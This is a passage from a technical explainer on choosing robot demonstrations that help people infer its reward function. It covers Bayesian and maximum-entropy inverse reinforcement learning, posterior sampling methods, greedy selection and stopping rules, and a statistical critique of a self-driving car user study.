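The six combinations give five distinct models, because the two versions coincide when the viewer judges distance by manoeuvre, which makes it either zero or infinite. A distance of zero is within any tolerance, and exp(0) is 1, so both versions keep w without penalty. An infinite distance exceeds any tolerance, and exp(−∞) is 0, so both eliminate w. The exact learner is the top left model with τ = 0.

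With a tolerance, the teacher has to choose demonstrations that would be worse than optimal by more than τ under the wrong reward function. If τ = 1 and distance is measured by reward, the viewer learns nothing from the two maps in the worked example, because the robot's choice on each is at most one point worse than the best choice under any of the three candidates. To eliminate a mud cost of 1, the teacher could show the robot taking eight extra steps to avoid three patches, which would be a five-point mistake at that cost. To eliminate a mud cost of 5, it could show the robot crossing two patches when avoiding them would take eight extra steps.

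### The link to maximum-entropy IRL

The probabilistic model that measures distance by reward is equivalent to an established method. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a probability distribution over whole trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals and expresses no other preference. The principle of maximum entropy picks out one such distribution. In a world without chance, and with λ added to match Huang and colleagues' notation, it is

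P(ξ | w) = exp(λ w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and the probability grows exponentially with the reward. Now let ξ_w be the best trajectory under w, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(λ w · φ(ξ_w)). The numerator becomes

exp(−λ (w · φ(ξ_w) − w · φ(ξ))) = exp(−λd)

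This is Huang and colleagues' penalty for a shortfall in reward. They arrive at the same model as Ziebart and colleagues, but they assume an optimal demonstrator and a noisy observer, whereas Ziebart and colleagues assumed a noisy demonstrator and a competent observer.

The equivalence requires the denominator, which Huang and colleagues left out of their experiments because it made very little difference to their results. In the mud example, however, leaving it out changes the posterior after the first map to 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, so the viewer no longer favours a cost of 5 over 3. The detour is optimal at both costs, and the simplified formula does not account for how much better it is than the alternative. After both maps, the probability of the true cost is 0.58 without the denominator and 0.51 with it.

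Maximum-entropy IRL also differs from Bayesian IRL in that it assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, while the softmax in Bayesian IRL assigns them to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The trajectory-based model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-based model gives each of the two possible first moves a probability of one half, so the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. More generally, the action-based model gives less probability to paths with many branches, and the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

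Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips not used to fit the models, the route predicted by the maximum-entropy model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model, a small but statistically significant difference. This gives a teacher only a weak reason to prefer one likelihood to the other, because the study tested how people choose routes and not how they interpret the routes that others choose. In the example with mud, the two likelihoods are the same because each map offers a single choice between two routes.

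### Setting the tolerances without human data

Huang and colleagues had no measurements of how imprecise people are, so they chose τ and λ by reasoning about how people learn. People can learn from examples, so the tolerance can't be so large that every demonstration fits almost every reward function. People are also imprecise, so it can't be so small that one demonstration is enough to identify the reward function. A plausible learner should therefore benefit from several examples.

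For each model, they tried eleven values, from 0.00001 to 100,000 in steps of a factor of ten. They kept those for which the probability of the true reward function rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last, then picked the value that led the teacher to show the most distinct examples.

This is a reasonable way to start, but the resulting numbers don't describe any real person. The rule favours settings that need many examples, so it almost guarantees that the approximate models will show more examples than the exact one. The grid is also coarse. In the mud example, three neighbouring values of β on such a grid gave probabilities of 0.34, 0.51 and over 0.999.

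Huang and colleagues then tested what happens when the teacher assumes the wrong model, using simulated learners that each followed one of the models perfectly. Each learner necessarily did best with the examples chosen for it. The exact learner did equally well with every sequence, even a random one, because each sequence contained enough information to eliminate every wrong candidate reward function. The random sequence taught the approximate learners very little. The examples chosen by position worked best across the learners, so position is a sensible measure for a teacher who doesn't know what kind of viewer to expect. In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Huang and colleagues conclude that their models don't fully capture how people extrapolate from examples, so real viewers may resemble none of these learners.

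### Computing the posterior

With three candidates, anyone can work out the posterior on paper. Real weights can take any value, so a teacher has to approximate.

The simplest approach is to use a fixed sample of candidate weights. Huang and colleagues draw the candidates uniformly at random and apply Bayes' rule to each. Planning takes the most computation, since the teacher needs the optimal trajectory for every candidate in every environment. After that, each new demonstration takes one multiplication per candidate. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in the workshop volume collected by Alon and colleagues, point out that the computation such methods need grows linearly with the number of candidates. Huang and colleagues had 21,216 driving environments to choose from, so 1,000 candidates would require more than 21 million optimal trajectories.

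The probability of a candidate also depends on which other candidates are in the sample. If the viewer in the mud example also considers costs of 2.9 and 3.1, the probability of exactly 3 after both maps falls from 0.51 to 0.25. The viewer's understanding is no worse, because almost all of the lost probability has moved to these two costs, which predict nearly the same behaviour as 3.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) doesn't need a fixed list. It moves at random through the space of reward functions in such a way that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and the places it visits serve as the sample. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

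1. Start from a random reward function and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small random change to the reward function.
3. Check whether the old policy is still optimal. If it isn't, plan again, starting from the old policy.
4. Compute the prior and the likelihood of the new reward function. If the new posterior probability is higher than the old one, move there. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
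5. Repeat from the second step.

The fourth step uses only a ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1. But it may have to plan thousands of times, because the likelihood depends on action values, and finding these requires working out how to act optimally under each proposed reward function.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with an algorithm called ValueWalk, which proposes action values and works backwards to the rewards. The backward step is easy:

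R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a step with an action value of −1.9 leads to a square where the best action is worth −1. The reward for the step must be −1.9 + 0.9 = −1. The algorithm uses the proposed action values to compute the likelihood and the resulting rewards to compute the prior, so it never has to plan. The calculation is also smooth enough to have a gradient, which lets the algorithm make long moves towards probable regions instead of short random ones.

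Bajgar and colleagues measured how many seconds each method took to produce one effective sample, meaning one that counts as independent of the others. They also sped up PolicyWalk by giving it the same gradient-based moves.

| Method | Grid of 9 squares | Grid of 36 squares | Grid of 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
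| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 effective samples on the largest grid would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' samples directly and found no significant difference. The samples also showed an ambiguity that a single best guess would hide. The agent always headed for a final square with a true reward of 10, but the posterior allowed that square a slightly negative reward if the other squares were negative too, since the agent might have been going there only to escape them.

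Choudhury and colleagues use ValueWalk to estimate what a viewer believes after a set of demonstrations, so they don't need a fixed set of candidate reward functions. The method is still slow for larger problems. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics processor. A teacher may also have to run it many times. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a machine chooses which demonstrations to request and samples the posterior from scratch after each new one. A particle filter, which Lee and colleagues use to track one person's beliefs, updates the existing sample instead.

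ValueWalk suits problems in which every state can have its own reward. The delivery robot's reward has only two weights, so the penalty for mud must be the same everywhere, but an arbitrary set of action values would almost always imply different penalties in different places. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used ValueWalk in an environment where each state had a separate random reward, and PolicyWalk in a more structured one.

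Variational methods are faster because they fit a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the posterior instead of sampling from it. One of them, AVRIL, finished the same control tasks in 1 to 5 minutes, but it is overconfident. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AVRIL on 100 random grids and found that its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. The paper's own method applies the variational approach to action values, and its intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. It can also learn from the raw screen images of Atari games, which are far beyond what MCMC can handle. If a teacher used AVRIL to model the viewer, the viewer would seem surer than a careful Bayesian would be, as would also happen if β were set too high.

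### When the true reward function isn't among the candidates

Choudhury and colleagues note that methods with a fixed candidate set need the true reward function to be in it. A teacher knows the true weights, so it can easily add them to the sample in its own model, but it can't add them to the candidates a person considers. Someone who has never thought of 3 as a possible penalty for mud, or who doesn't know that recharging stations matter, will look for the best explanation among wrong reward functions.

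Suppose the viewer considers only two possible penalties for mud, 1 and 5. The first two maps rule out both for an exact learner, leaving it with no explanation, while the softmax viewer assigns each a probability of 50%. If the teacher then shows ten maps on which the robot declines a six-step detour, the viewer becomes 96% sure that the penalty is 1. Ten maps on which the robot accepts a two-step detour would instead convince the viewer that the penalty is 5. All the demonstrations are truthful, but the teacher's choice of maps determines which wrong belief the viewer adopts.

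More evidence doesn't fix this. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example in which an observer thinks the probability of an event is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, the observer's belief in 0.8 still approaches certainty exponentially fast, although it starts to do so later than if 0.8 were true. If the true probability is 0.5, the two candidates are equally wrong, but at least 32% of the time the observer will be strongly convinced that one is better.

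*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) attributes the problem to Bayesian updating, which compares the candidates with one another but does not test whether any of them is right. For robots that learn from people, the paper proposes checking how well the candidates explain the behaviour. The same check would expose the problem with the mud. A viewer who believes that the penalty for mud is 1 would give the robot's choices on the first two maps a joint probability of 0.256, and so would a viewer who believes that it is 5. This is only slightly above 0.25, the probability of those choices if the robot had tossed a coin on each map.

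## How the teacher searches for the best demonstrations

A teacher with a learner model can predict what any demonstration would do to a viewer's beliefs, so choosing demonstrations becomes an optimisation problem. Huang and colleagues write it as

choose E₁, …, Eₙ to maximise P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

where w* stands for the true weights, each E is an environment, and ξᵢ is the agent's optimal trajectory in environment Eᵢ. The teacher picks the situation and leaves the behaviour as it is, so each demonstration shows what the delivery robot really does on that map. The collection as a whole isn't typical, though, because it contains many more close decisions than the robot would meet on an ordinary day.

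Larian and colleagues mainly want to limit the number of environments, so their teacher picks those first. When it taught by demonstration alone, it needed an average of 4.3 grid worlds or 5.5 lava mazes to produce every constraint available in the training environments. Limiting the number of environments would also make sense for human viewers, who need time to take in each new map.

The probability of w* can be a misleading score, since a viewer who is slightly wrong about the weights may still predict the agent well. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) score a belief by how well it predicts the agent's actions. For each policy the viewer considers possible, they calculate the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent, then average these shares, weighted by the viewer's probability for each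 policy. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein have a similar aim in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025). They take demonstrations from the parts of the state space that do most to align the viewer's belief with optimal behaviour.

### Greedy selection on the mud maps

Huang and colleagues' 21,216 driving environments yield about 5 × 10³⁶ different sets of ten, far too many to compare. An efficient exact method is unlikely to exist for problems of this kind. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) studied how to teach people to sort images, such as those of butterflies and moths. It proved that finding the smallest set of examples that brings a learner's expected error below a given level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

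Teachers therefore usually search greedily. Huang and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. For every available environment, compute what the probability of w* would be if the viewer also saw the agent's trajectory there.
2. Add the environment that gives the highest probability.
3. Repeat with the updated beliefs until no environment raises the probability or the sequence contains ten examples.

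Choosing ten examples this way takes about 212,000 evaluations of the posterior.

The viewer from the earlier example thinks a patch of mud is equally likely to cost 1, 3 or 5 points, knows that a step costs 1, and has a β of 1. The true cost of mud is 3. Suppose the teacher has four kinds of map and can use each kind more than once. Each number in the table is the probability the viewer assigns to the true cost after the teacher adds that map.

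| Map to add | As the first example | After one two-step detour | After that and a declined four-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes a two-step detour | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Robot declines a four-step detour | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Robot declines a six-step detour | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| No mud | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Two maps tie for best. If the teacher picks the one with the two-step detour, the probability of the true cost rises from 0.33 to 0.37. Showing the same detour again would lower it to 0.35. The teacher instead adds the map where the agent declines a four-step detour, which raises the probability to 0.51.

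An extra demonstration can therefore mislead the viewer, even when the robot behaves exactly as it should under its reward function. After the first detour, the viewer leans towards a mud penalty of 5 and gives a second detour a probability of 0.78, averaged over the three candidates. Someone who knew that the penalty was 3 would give it 0.73. A demonstration makes the viewer less confident in the true reward function whenever the behaviour is less probable under that function than under the viewer's current average.

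This can't happen with an exact learner, who never eliminates the true weights if they make no mistakes. It also can't happen in the version Huang and colleagues used in their experiments, which omits the softmax denominator, because the true weights always have a likelihood of 1 and no rival can have a higher one. In that version, with λ = 1, the second detour raises the probability of the true cost from 0.42 to 0.47.

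The best demonstration also depends on the viewer's prior beliefs. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) finds that good teaching examples overshoot the target to compensate for a learner whose prior lies on the other side of it. Suppose a viewer thinks the penalty for mud is probably low, and assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to penalties of 1, 3 and 5. The two-step detour raises the probability of the true penalty, 3, from 0.30 to 0.46, and a second one raises it to 0.54. The declined four-step detour would have lowered that probability to 0.27 if shown first, but after the two detours it becomes the better choice and raises the probability to 0.64.

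### What the greedy guarantee covers

Cakmak and Lopes's guarantee for greedy selection relies on the score being submodular, or having diminishing returns. This means that an example never adds more to the score of a large set than to that of a smaller set within it. The number of candidates eliminated is submodular for both an exact learner and a learner with a tolerance, so the greedy set eliminates at least 63% as many candidates as the best set of the same size.

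Huang and colleagues extend the claim to the posterior probability of w*, but that probability isn't submodular. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates, including w*, and each demonstration eliminates a different wrong one. The probability of w* rises from 1/4 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 1. The gains increase from 1/12 to 1/6 to 1/2, whereas submodularity requires diminishing returns.

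The greedy teacher still picks the same examples under either score, because eliminating more candidates always raises the probability of the survivors. However, the 63% guarantee ensures little about what the viewer ends up believing. If ten demonstrations could eliminate all 999 wrong candidates out of 1,000, greedy selection is only guaranteed to eliminate 632 of them. The true reward function would then be one of 368 survivors, with a probability of about 0.3%. Greedy selection may do much better in practice.

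Singla and colleagues obtain a guarantee for learners who never eliminate a hypothesis. Their algorithm starts each hypothesis with a weight equal to its prior probability and multiplies that weight by a number below 1 whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. The algorithm never rescales the weights to add up to 1, and no example contradicts the true hypothesis, so the true hypothesis keeps its original weight. At each step, the algorithm greedily picks the example that most reduces the total weight of the wrong hypotheses, counting each in proportion to how many images it would misclassify. The total reduction is submodular because an example that halves a weight removes less weight when other examples have already reduced it.

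Using this substitute score loosens the guarantee. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/3 and the teacher wants an expected error of at most 5%, the greedy set can be up to about 4.1 times as large as the smallest set that would achieve an error of 0.8%. The same reasoning applies to Huang and colleagues' probabilistic models without the denominator, since they also don't change the weight of the true reward function. It doesn't apply to the full softmax, because there the true reward function loses weight too.

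In Singla and colleagues' experiments, 1,600 online workers learned to classify synthetic insects, butterflies and moths, and woodpeckers. For the synthetic insects and the woodpeckers, the greedy teacher's examples led to significantly fewer errors than those of a teacher that assumed exact learners. Its advantage over random examples was significant only for the synthetic insects. This is good evidence that allowing for inexact learners can improve the examples a teacher chooses for people, though classifying a picture is a simpler inference than working out a reward function from a route.

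### Sampling examples instead of maximising

Cognitive scientists have a closely related rule, Bayesian Teaching, in which the teacher chooses examples at random but favours the ones that teach best:

P(example | target) ∝ P(learner infers target | example) × P(example)

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use Bayesian teaching to compare many ways of explaining AI systems. They divide each method into a target, an explanation, a model of the learner and a rule for choosing explanations, so that researchers can test each part separately. For the delivery robot, the target is w* and the explanation is a set of trajectories. The last factor in the formula, P(example), can give more weight to examples that are simple or easy to produce. If all examples are equal in these respects, the factor drops out of the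 formula.

For the first choice in the mud example, a teacher following this rule picks each of the two most informative maps 26% of the time, the declined six-step detour 25% of the time and the map without mud 23% of the time, which is hardly better than choosing at random. *Showing versus Doing* raises the learner's probability to a power, which controls how strongly the teacher prefers good examples. With an exponent of 10, the teacher picks the map without mud only 11% of the time, and as the exponent grows, the teacher gets closer to always picking one of the two most informative maps.

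Sampling suits a model of human teachers, who don't always find the best example. A program has less reason to show a map that it has calculated to be useless. Yang and colleagues note that a program can just pick the best example, which also avoids computing the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They see sampling as a way to learn how effective the near-best explanations are. Sampling can also give broader coverage. For example, one method explains image classifiers by highlighting the parts of a picture that matter. The single best highlight would probably cover only one important region, whereas an average over many highlights is likely to include all of them.

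Either approach can require a great deal of computation. As *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (2016) explains, a learner needs only samples from its posterior, but a teacher must simulate the learner, so it has to approximate the posterior distribution itself. The paper's method chose documents to teach the topics found in a database of 1,000 films. The computation required grew in proportion to the number of words, and choosing whole books was still infeasible.

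### Looking more than one example ahead

A greedy teacher can miss examples that work only in combination. Suppose that on two more maps the delivery robot must either cross two patches of mud or take six extra steps, options it values equally. It happens to take the detour on one map and cross the mud on the other. Either map alone leaves the probability of the true cost at 0.33, because one wrong candidate gains as much probability as the other loses. Together, the two maps raise it to 0.88.

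With these maps added to the original four, the greedy teacher still starts with the two-step detour because it gives the largest immediate gain. It then adds the map on which the robot crosses two patches, raising the probability to 0.57. It needs a third example, the other new map, to reach 0.89. A teacher that planned two choices ahead would have reached almost the same probability with two examples.

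Qian and Unhelkar look further ahead by treating teaching as a Markov decision process. The states are the beliefs a viewer might hold, the actions are the examples the teacher could show, and Bayes' rule gives the next belief. They solve it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of examples as paths through a tree. The root is the viewer's current belief, each branch adds an example, and each node holds the resulting belief. The algorithm repeatedly follows a promising path, extends it, completes the sequence with simulated choices and scores the outcome. It passes that score back along the path, so later rounds concentrate on sequences that scored well. After the last round, it returns the best example to show next.

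In Qian and Unhelkar's implementation, each example is a trajectory of five steps. Swapping the true weights among the features gives the viewer between 24 and 32 candidate policies for each of three simulated robots, one of which has about 80,000 states. With simulated viewers, tree search beat Huang and colleagues' greedy method, random selection and a rule of thumb based on action values on all three robots, provided the teacher had the right model of the viewer. Qian and Unhelkar report that tree search still improved viewers' knowledge when the model was wrong.

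Their experiment with 24 people leaves open whether tree search helps human viewers. Each participant saw greedily chosen examples for one robot, requested all the examples for another, and for the third could mix their own requests with examples from the tree search. On a recycling robot, people who used the mixture predicted 90% of actions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw the greedy examples. But people who requested every example themselves did about as well as the mixture group, so the freedom to ask may explain the improvement. Across the three robots, the teaching method had no statistically significant effect on people's predictions.

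### When to stop

Huang and colleagues' teacher stops when no further example would raise the probability of w*. For the exact learner, it stopped after one demonstration, because every candidate set of weights in that environment led to a slightly different trajectory. The longest sequence for any of their learner models had eight examples, so none reached the limit of ten.

This rule can also end the lesson too early. If the only maps available were the two on which the robot's choices tie, neither alone would raise the viewer's probability. The teacher would stop before showing anything, although showing both would have raised that probability from 0.33 to 0.88. With a more varied set of maps, the lesson can instead run too long, because a softmax viewer can gain a little from new examples indefinitely.

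A fixed budget avoids both problems and lets researchers compare methods on the same number of examples. Qian and Unhelkar allowed 25 actions per robot, or five trajectories if the teacher chose them all. The algorithm of Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, in principle continues until the modelled viewer is certain of the agent's true policy, but they capped the number of examples in their experiments. Reaching the budget doesn't show how much the viewer has understood. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* weighs the learner's progress against the effort of teaching. If examples barely change a learner's beliefs, further examples may not be worth the effort.

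The teacher can also keep adding demonstrations until it can bound the viewer's remaining error. Singla and colleagues' algorithm stops when the weighted error left in the wrong hypotheses falls below the target error multiplied by the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Suppose a viewer who believed the mud penalty was 1 or 5 would mispredict 40% of the robot's routes, and the teacher wants an expected error of at most 5%. With equal priors, the weighted error starts at 0.267 and must fall below 0.017. If the teacher uses Huang and colleagues' model without the denominator and with λ = 1, a two-step detour and a declined four-step detour together reduce the weighted error by a factor of 2.7. The teacher needs three such pairs, or six demonstrations, after which the viewer's modelled error is 3.6%.

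Bounding the error is more practical than requiring a high probability for w*. If the viewer were choosing between mud costs of 2.9, 3 and 3.1, it would take about 1,850 such pairs under the full softmax to raise the probability of exactly 3 to 95%, even though the predictions would have been nearly perfect from the start.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a bound for a different situation. In their work, the learner is a robot that receives demonstrations from a person and has to decide when it has seen enough. It has enough, by their definition, when

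P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

Trinh and colleagues rescale regret so that 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than acting at random. The person's reward function is unknown, so the robot draws many reward functions from its posterior and computes its regret under each. With α at 95%, it takes the 95th percentile of these values, adjusted upwards to allow for the limited number of samples. If the result is at most ε, the robot stops requesting demonstrations.

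Trinh and colleagues compared this regret rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the robot's policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts a set of demonstrations that the robot held back from training. In simulated grid and driving tasks, the unchanged-policy rule often misjudged whether the robot had learned enough. A stable policy may mean only that the recent demonstrations were redundant. Stopping when no example brings a gain has the same weakness. In a study with 11 people, with ε set to 0.3, the robot needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task under the regret rule, compared with 45% to 69% under the simpler rules. Participants also gave the regret rule's policies higher average ratings, but those differences were not statistically significant.

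*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why a machine learner that chooses where to request demonstrations can expect to reach low regret after a limited number of them. If its policy still has high regret, its action in some state must be clearly worse than the best one. A demonstration from a suitable starting point will then provide at least a certain amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain that much information only a limited number of times. For example, three equally likely candidate reward functions give about 1.6 bits of uncertainty. If each demonstration provided at least 0.1 bits on average, the learner would need no more than about 16.

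Both results concern machines that can inspect their own posterior. When the learner is a person, the teacher knows the true reward function and can calculate how harmful each mistaken belief would be, but it has to guess which ones the person holds. A bound computed from the teacher's model of the learner may not hold for the real person.

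## Whether selected demonstrations helped people predict a simulated car

Huang and colleagues tested their method on people as well as on simulated viewers. Participants watched clips of a simulated self-driving car, then tried to recognise its driving in new traffic. Some sequences of clips seemed to help more than others, but few of the differences are convincing given the number of comparisons.

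### The highway scenes

Every scene has a self-driving car and one other car on a three-lane highway. The self-driving car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and has to either merge into the right lane or drive on. The other car's lane, distance, speed and acceleration vary, which gives 21,216 scenes. These fall into four classes with two possible manoeuvres each.

| Class | Scenes | Situation | The car's two manoeuvres |
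|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | It must move into the right lane, where the other car is | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | The other car is ahead in the same lane | Stay behind, or change lanes to pass |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | The other car is behind in the same lane | Change lanes, or speed up |
| Other | 14,144 | The other car isn't in the way | Merge or drive on, depending on the goal |

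The last class makes up two-thirds of the scenes, so a random selection would be mostly uninformative.

The car's reward function has five features: how close it gets to the other car (weight −64), how sharply it accelerates or brakes (−0.1), how far its speed departs from the initial speed (−1), how much it turns (−0.1), and how far it is from its goal (−0.5). Huang and colleagues rescaled only the last four features to lie between 0 and 1, so the first weight isn't directly comparable with the rest. They describe the car as not overly cautious about keeping its distance. All participants learned about this one car, so the study can't show whether the method would work as well for a more cautious one.

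### Simulated viewers

The teacher assumed that viewers start with 1,000 randomly drawn sets of weights, all equally likely. In simulations comparing the learner models, the sequences chosen by position transferred best across viewers, and the exact learner needed just one scene.

The viewers in those simulations were exactly as cautious about rejecting reward functions as the teacher assumed. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a dissertation that extends the study, examined what happens when the teacher misjudges this caution. Viewers twice as cautious as assumed learned almost nothing from any sequence and ended up giving the true weights a probability close to zero. Viewers half as cautious as assumed did well with any sequence chosen by reward or position for an approximate learner, though they still couldn't learn from the random scenes or from the exact learner's single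 scene.

It is therefore safer for a teacher to assume that viewers are too cautious than not cautious enough. This matters here because the teacher picked its tolerances from values ten times apart, so even if people followed one of the models, the chosen setting could easily have been wrong by more than a factor of two.

### The test on people

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into six groups. Each group watched the sequence chosen for one learner model, one scene at a time. Afterwards, 30 people couldn't name the car's two possible goals, so the researchers excluded them for not paying attention. That left 161 people, or about 27 in each group.

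Participants had to recognise the car's driving in six new scenes, one for each manoeuvre in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. They were tested this way because they couldn't be expected to write down reward weights, and people find it hard to drive in someone else's style. For each scene they saw four trajectories, two of each manoeuvre in that class, and picked the one that best matched the car's style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was this rating if they were right and minus this rating if they were wrong.

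Someone who guessed every time with a confidence of 4 would average −2, because one guess in four would be right. Huang and colleagues plotted the group averages on an axis that runs from −2.5 to 1.5. A person who always gave a confidence of 5 would have to be right 65% of the time to average 1.5, so even the best group probably made many mistakes. Huang and colleagues also made the test easier by using three wrong trajectories in each scene that were clearly worse under the car's reward function, because they didn't want the options to look too similar.

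Among the approximate models, those that measure distance by position led to the best scores and those that measure it by reward led to the worst. The overall effect of the distance measure fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if there were no real effect. Whether the modelled viewer eliminated reward functions or only lowered their probability made no significant difference.

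Huang and colleagues suggest that people judge a reward function by whether the trajectory it predicts looks like the one they saw, not by comparing total rewards. People also seem to notice differences within a manoeuvre, such as whether a car merges close behind another or leaves a wide gap. A learner model based only on manoeuvres treats these two merges as identical.

The group that predicted best saw the sequence chosen for a viewer who measures distance by position and rules out any reward function outside a tolerance. It scored significantly higher than the group that saw the sequence chosen for an exact learner (p = 0.025). Most of the other groups that saw sequences chosen for approximate learners did little better than the exact learner's group, even though they saw more scenes.

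The p-value of 0.025 makes the result look stronger than it is, because Huang and colleagues used the same scores to find the best of the five models and to test it. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis. The highest-scoring group's lead is probably partly due to chance, and testing on the same data lets that chance lower the p-value. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, would raise it to 0.125.

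That correction may be too strict. Measuring distance by position had already worked better in the simulations, and only two of the five models do so. Correcting for two comparisons gives a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold. Testing a new group of participants would have resolved this better than either correction.

The groups were also small, with 27 people in each. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. Makin and Orban de Xivry add that small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

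Across the groups, the number of scenes people saw had almost no correlation with their scores (r = 0.03), although the best group saw more scenes than the exact learner's group, which saw only one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the quality of examples matters more than their quantity. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the number separately. Groups that saw more scenes also saw different ones, so a worse choice of scenes could have hidden any benefit of seeing more.

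### Selected scenes against random ones

Without selected demonstrations, passengers would learn from whatever the car happens to do. To imitate this, Huang and colleagues showed another 33 people eight random scenes, as many as in the longest selected sequence, and kept the data from 28 of them. People who had seen the best selected sequence scored higher than this group, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.23). The single scene selected for the exact learner seemed to teach people less than the eight random ones.

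All 28 people saw the same eight scenes, so the comparison depends heavily on which scenes were chosen. To avoid an unusually good or bad set, Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by the probability an exact learner would assign to the true weights, and used the median one.

An exact learner was a poor choice for this ranking. In the simulations, it identified the true weights with certainty from the random sequence. If the middle sequence was perfect by this measure, at least half of the 1,000 must have tied with it, and the ranking couldn't be used to find which of those would teach a person well. One of the approximate models would probably have separated them better, because random scenes were far less informative for those models.

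Huang and colleagues also recruited this group after the others. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend recruiting control groups at the same time as the other groups and assigning participants at random, because people recruited at different times may differ in other ways.

### People who saw only one manoeuvre

Huang and colleagues looked at the individual test scenes and found that people did well on manoeuvres they had seen before. People who had seen only the opposite manoeuvre did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car merge only in front of other cars tended to assume that it always merged in front.

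Huang and colleagues measured this by counting "helpful" scenes. For each test scene, they counted the clips in which the car had used the same manoeuvre. If there were none, they counted the clips of the opposite manoeuvre and made the number negative. If someone had seen three clips of the car merging in front and none of it merging behind, the count would be 3 for a test scene in which it merges in front and −3 for one in which it merges behind. If they had seen no merging clips, the count would be 0 for both.

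The correlation between this count and the groups' average scores was 0.83. Averages hide most of the variation between people, so the count would predict one person's answers much less well. The reported p-value, 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, is consistent with a calculation that used 42 data points, one for each of six test scenes in each of seven groups. These points aren't independent, because the same people produced all six of a group's averages. Huang and colleagues also devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same answers.

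People may still have been inferring rewards. A viewer who has only seen the delivery robot take a two-step detour thinks a mud penalty of 5 is more likely than the true penalty of 3, and so expects too many detours. Similarly, a passenger who only sees the car merge in front could reasonably conclude that it is more aggressive than it is. Seeing the opposite manoeuvre would correct this, and a good learner model should have led the teacher to show it. The models therefore at least underestimated how far people generalise from one-sided examples.

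Research on human learning also suggests that people need varied examples. Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, apply variation theory, which holds that people have to see an important feature vary before they can recognise it. The theory recommends four stages:

1. Repetition: the learner sees the same case several times.
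2. Contrast: one feature changes while everything else stays the same.
3. Generalisation: that feature stays fixed while everything else changes.
4. Fusion: everything changes, as it does in ordinary life.

Booth and colleagues classify Huang and colleagues' demonstrations as generalisation, because the scenes change while the car's policy stays the same. To provide contrast, a teacher could show a cautious car and an aggressive one in the same scene. The clips included no such comparison, so participants had to imagine how a different car would have driven.

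### Adding coverage to the objective

Huang and colleagues responded by rewarding the teacher for showing every manoeuvre, an idea that Huang and colleagues had already outlined in their 2016 abstract. The new objective is to maximise

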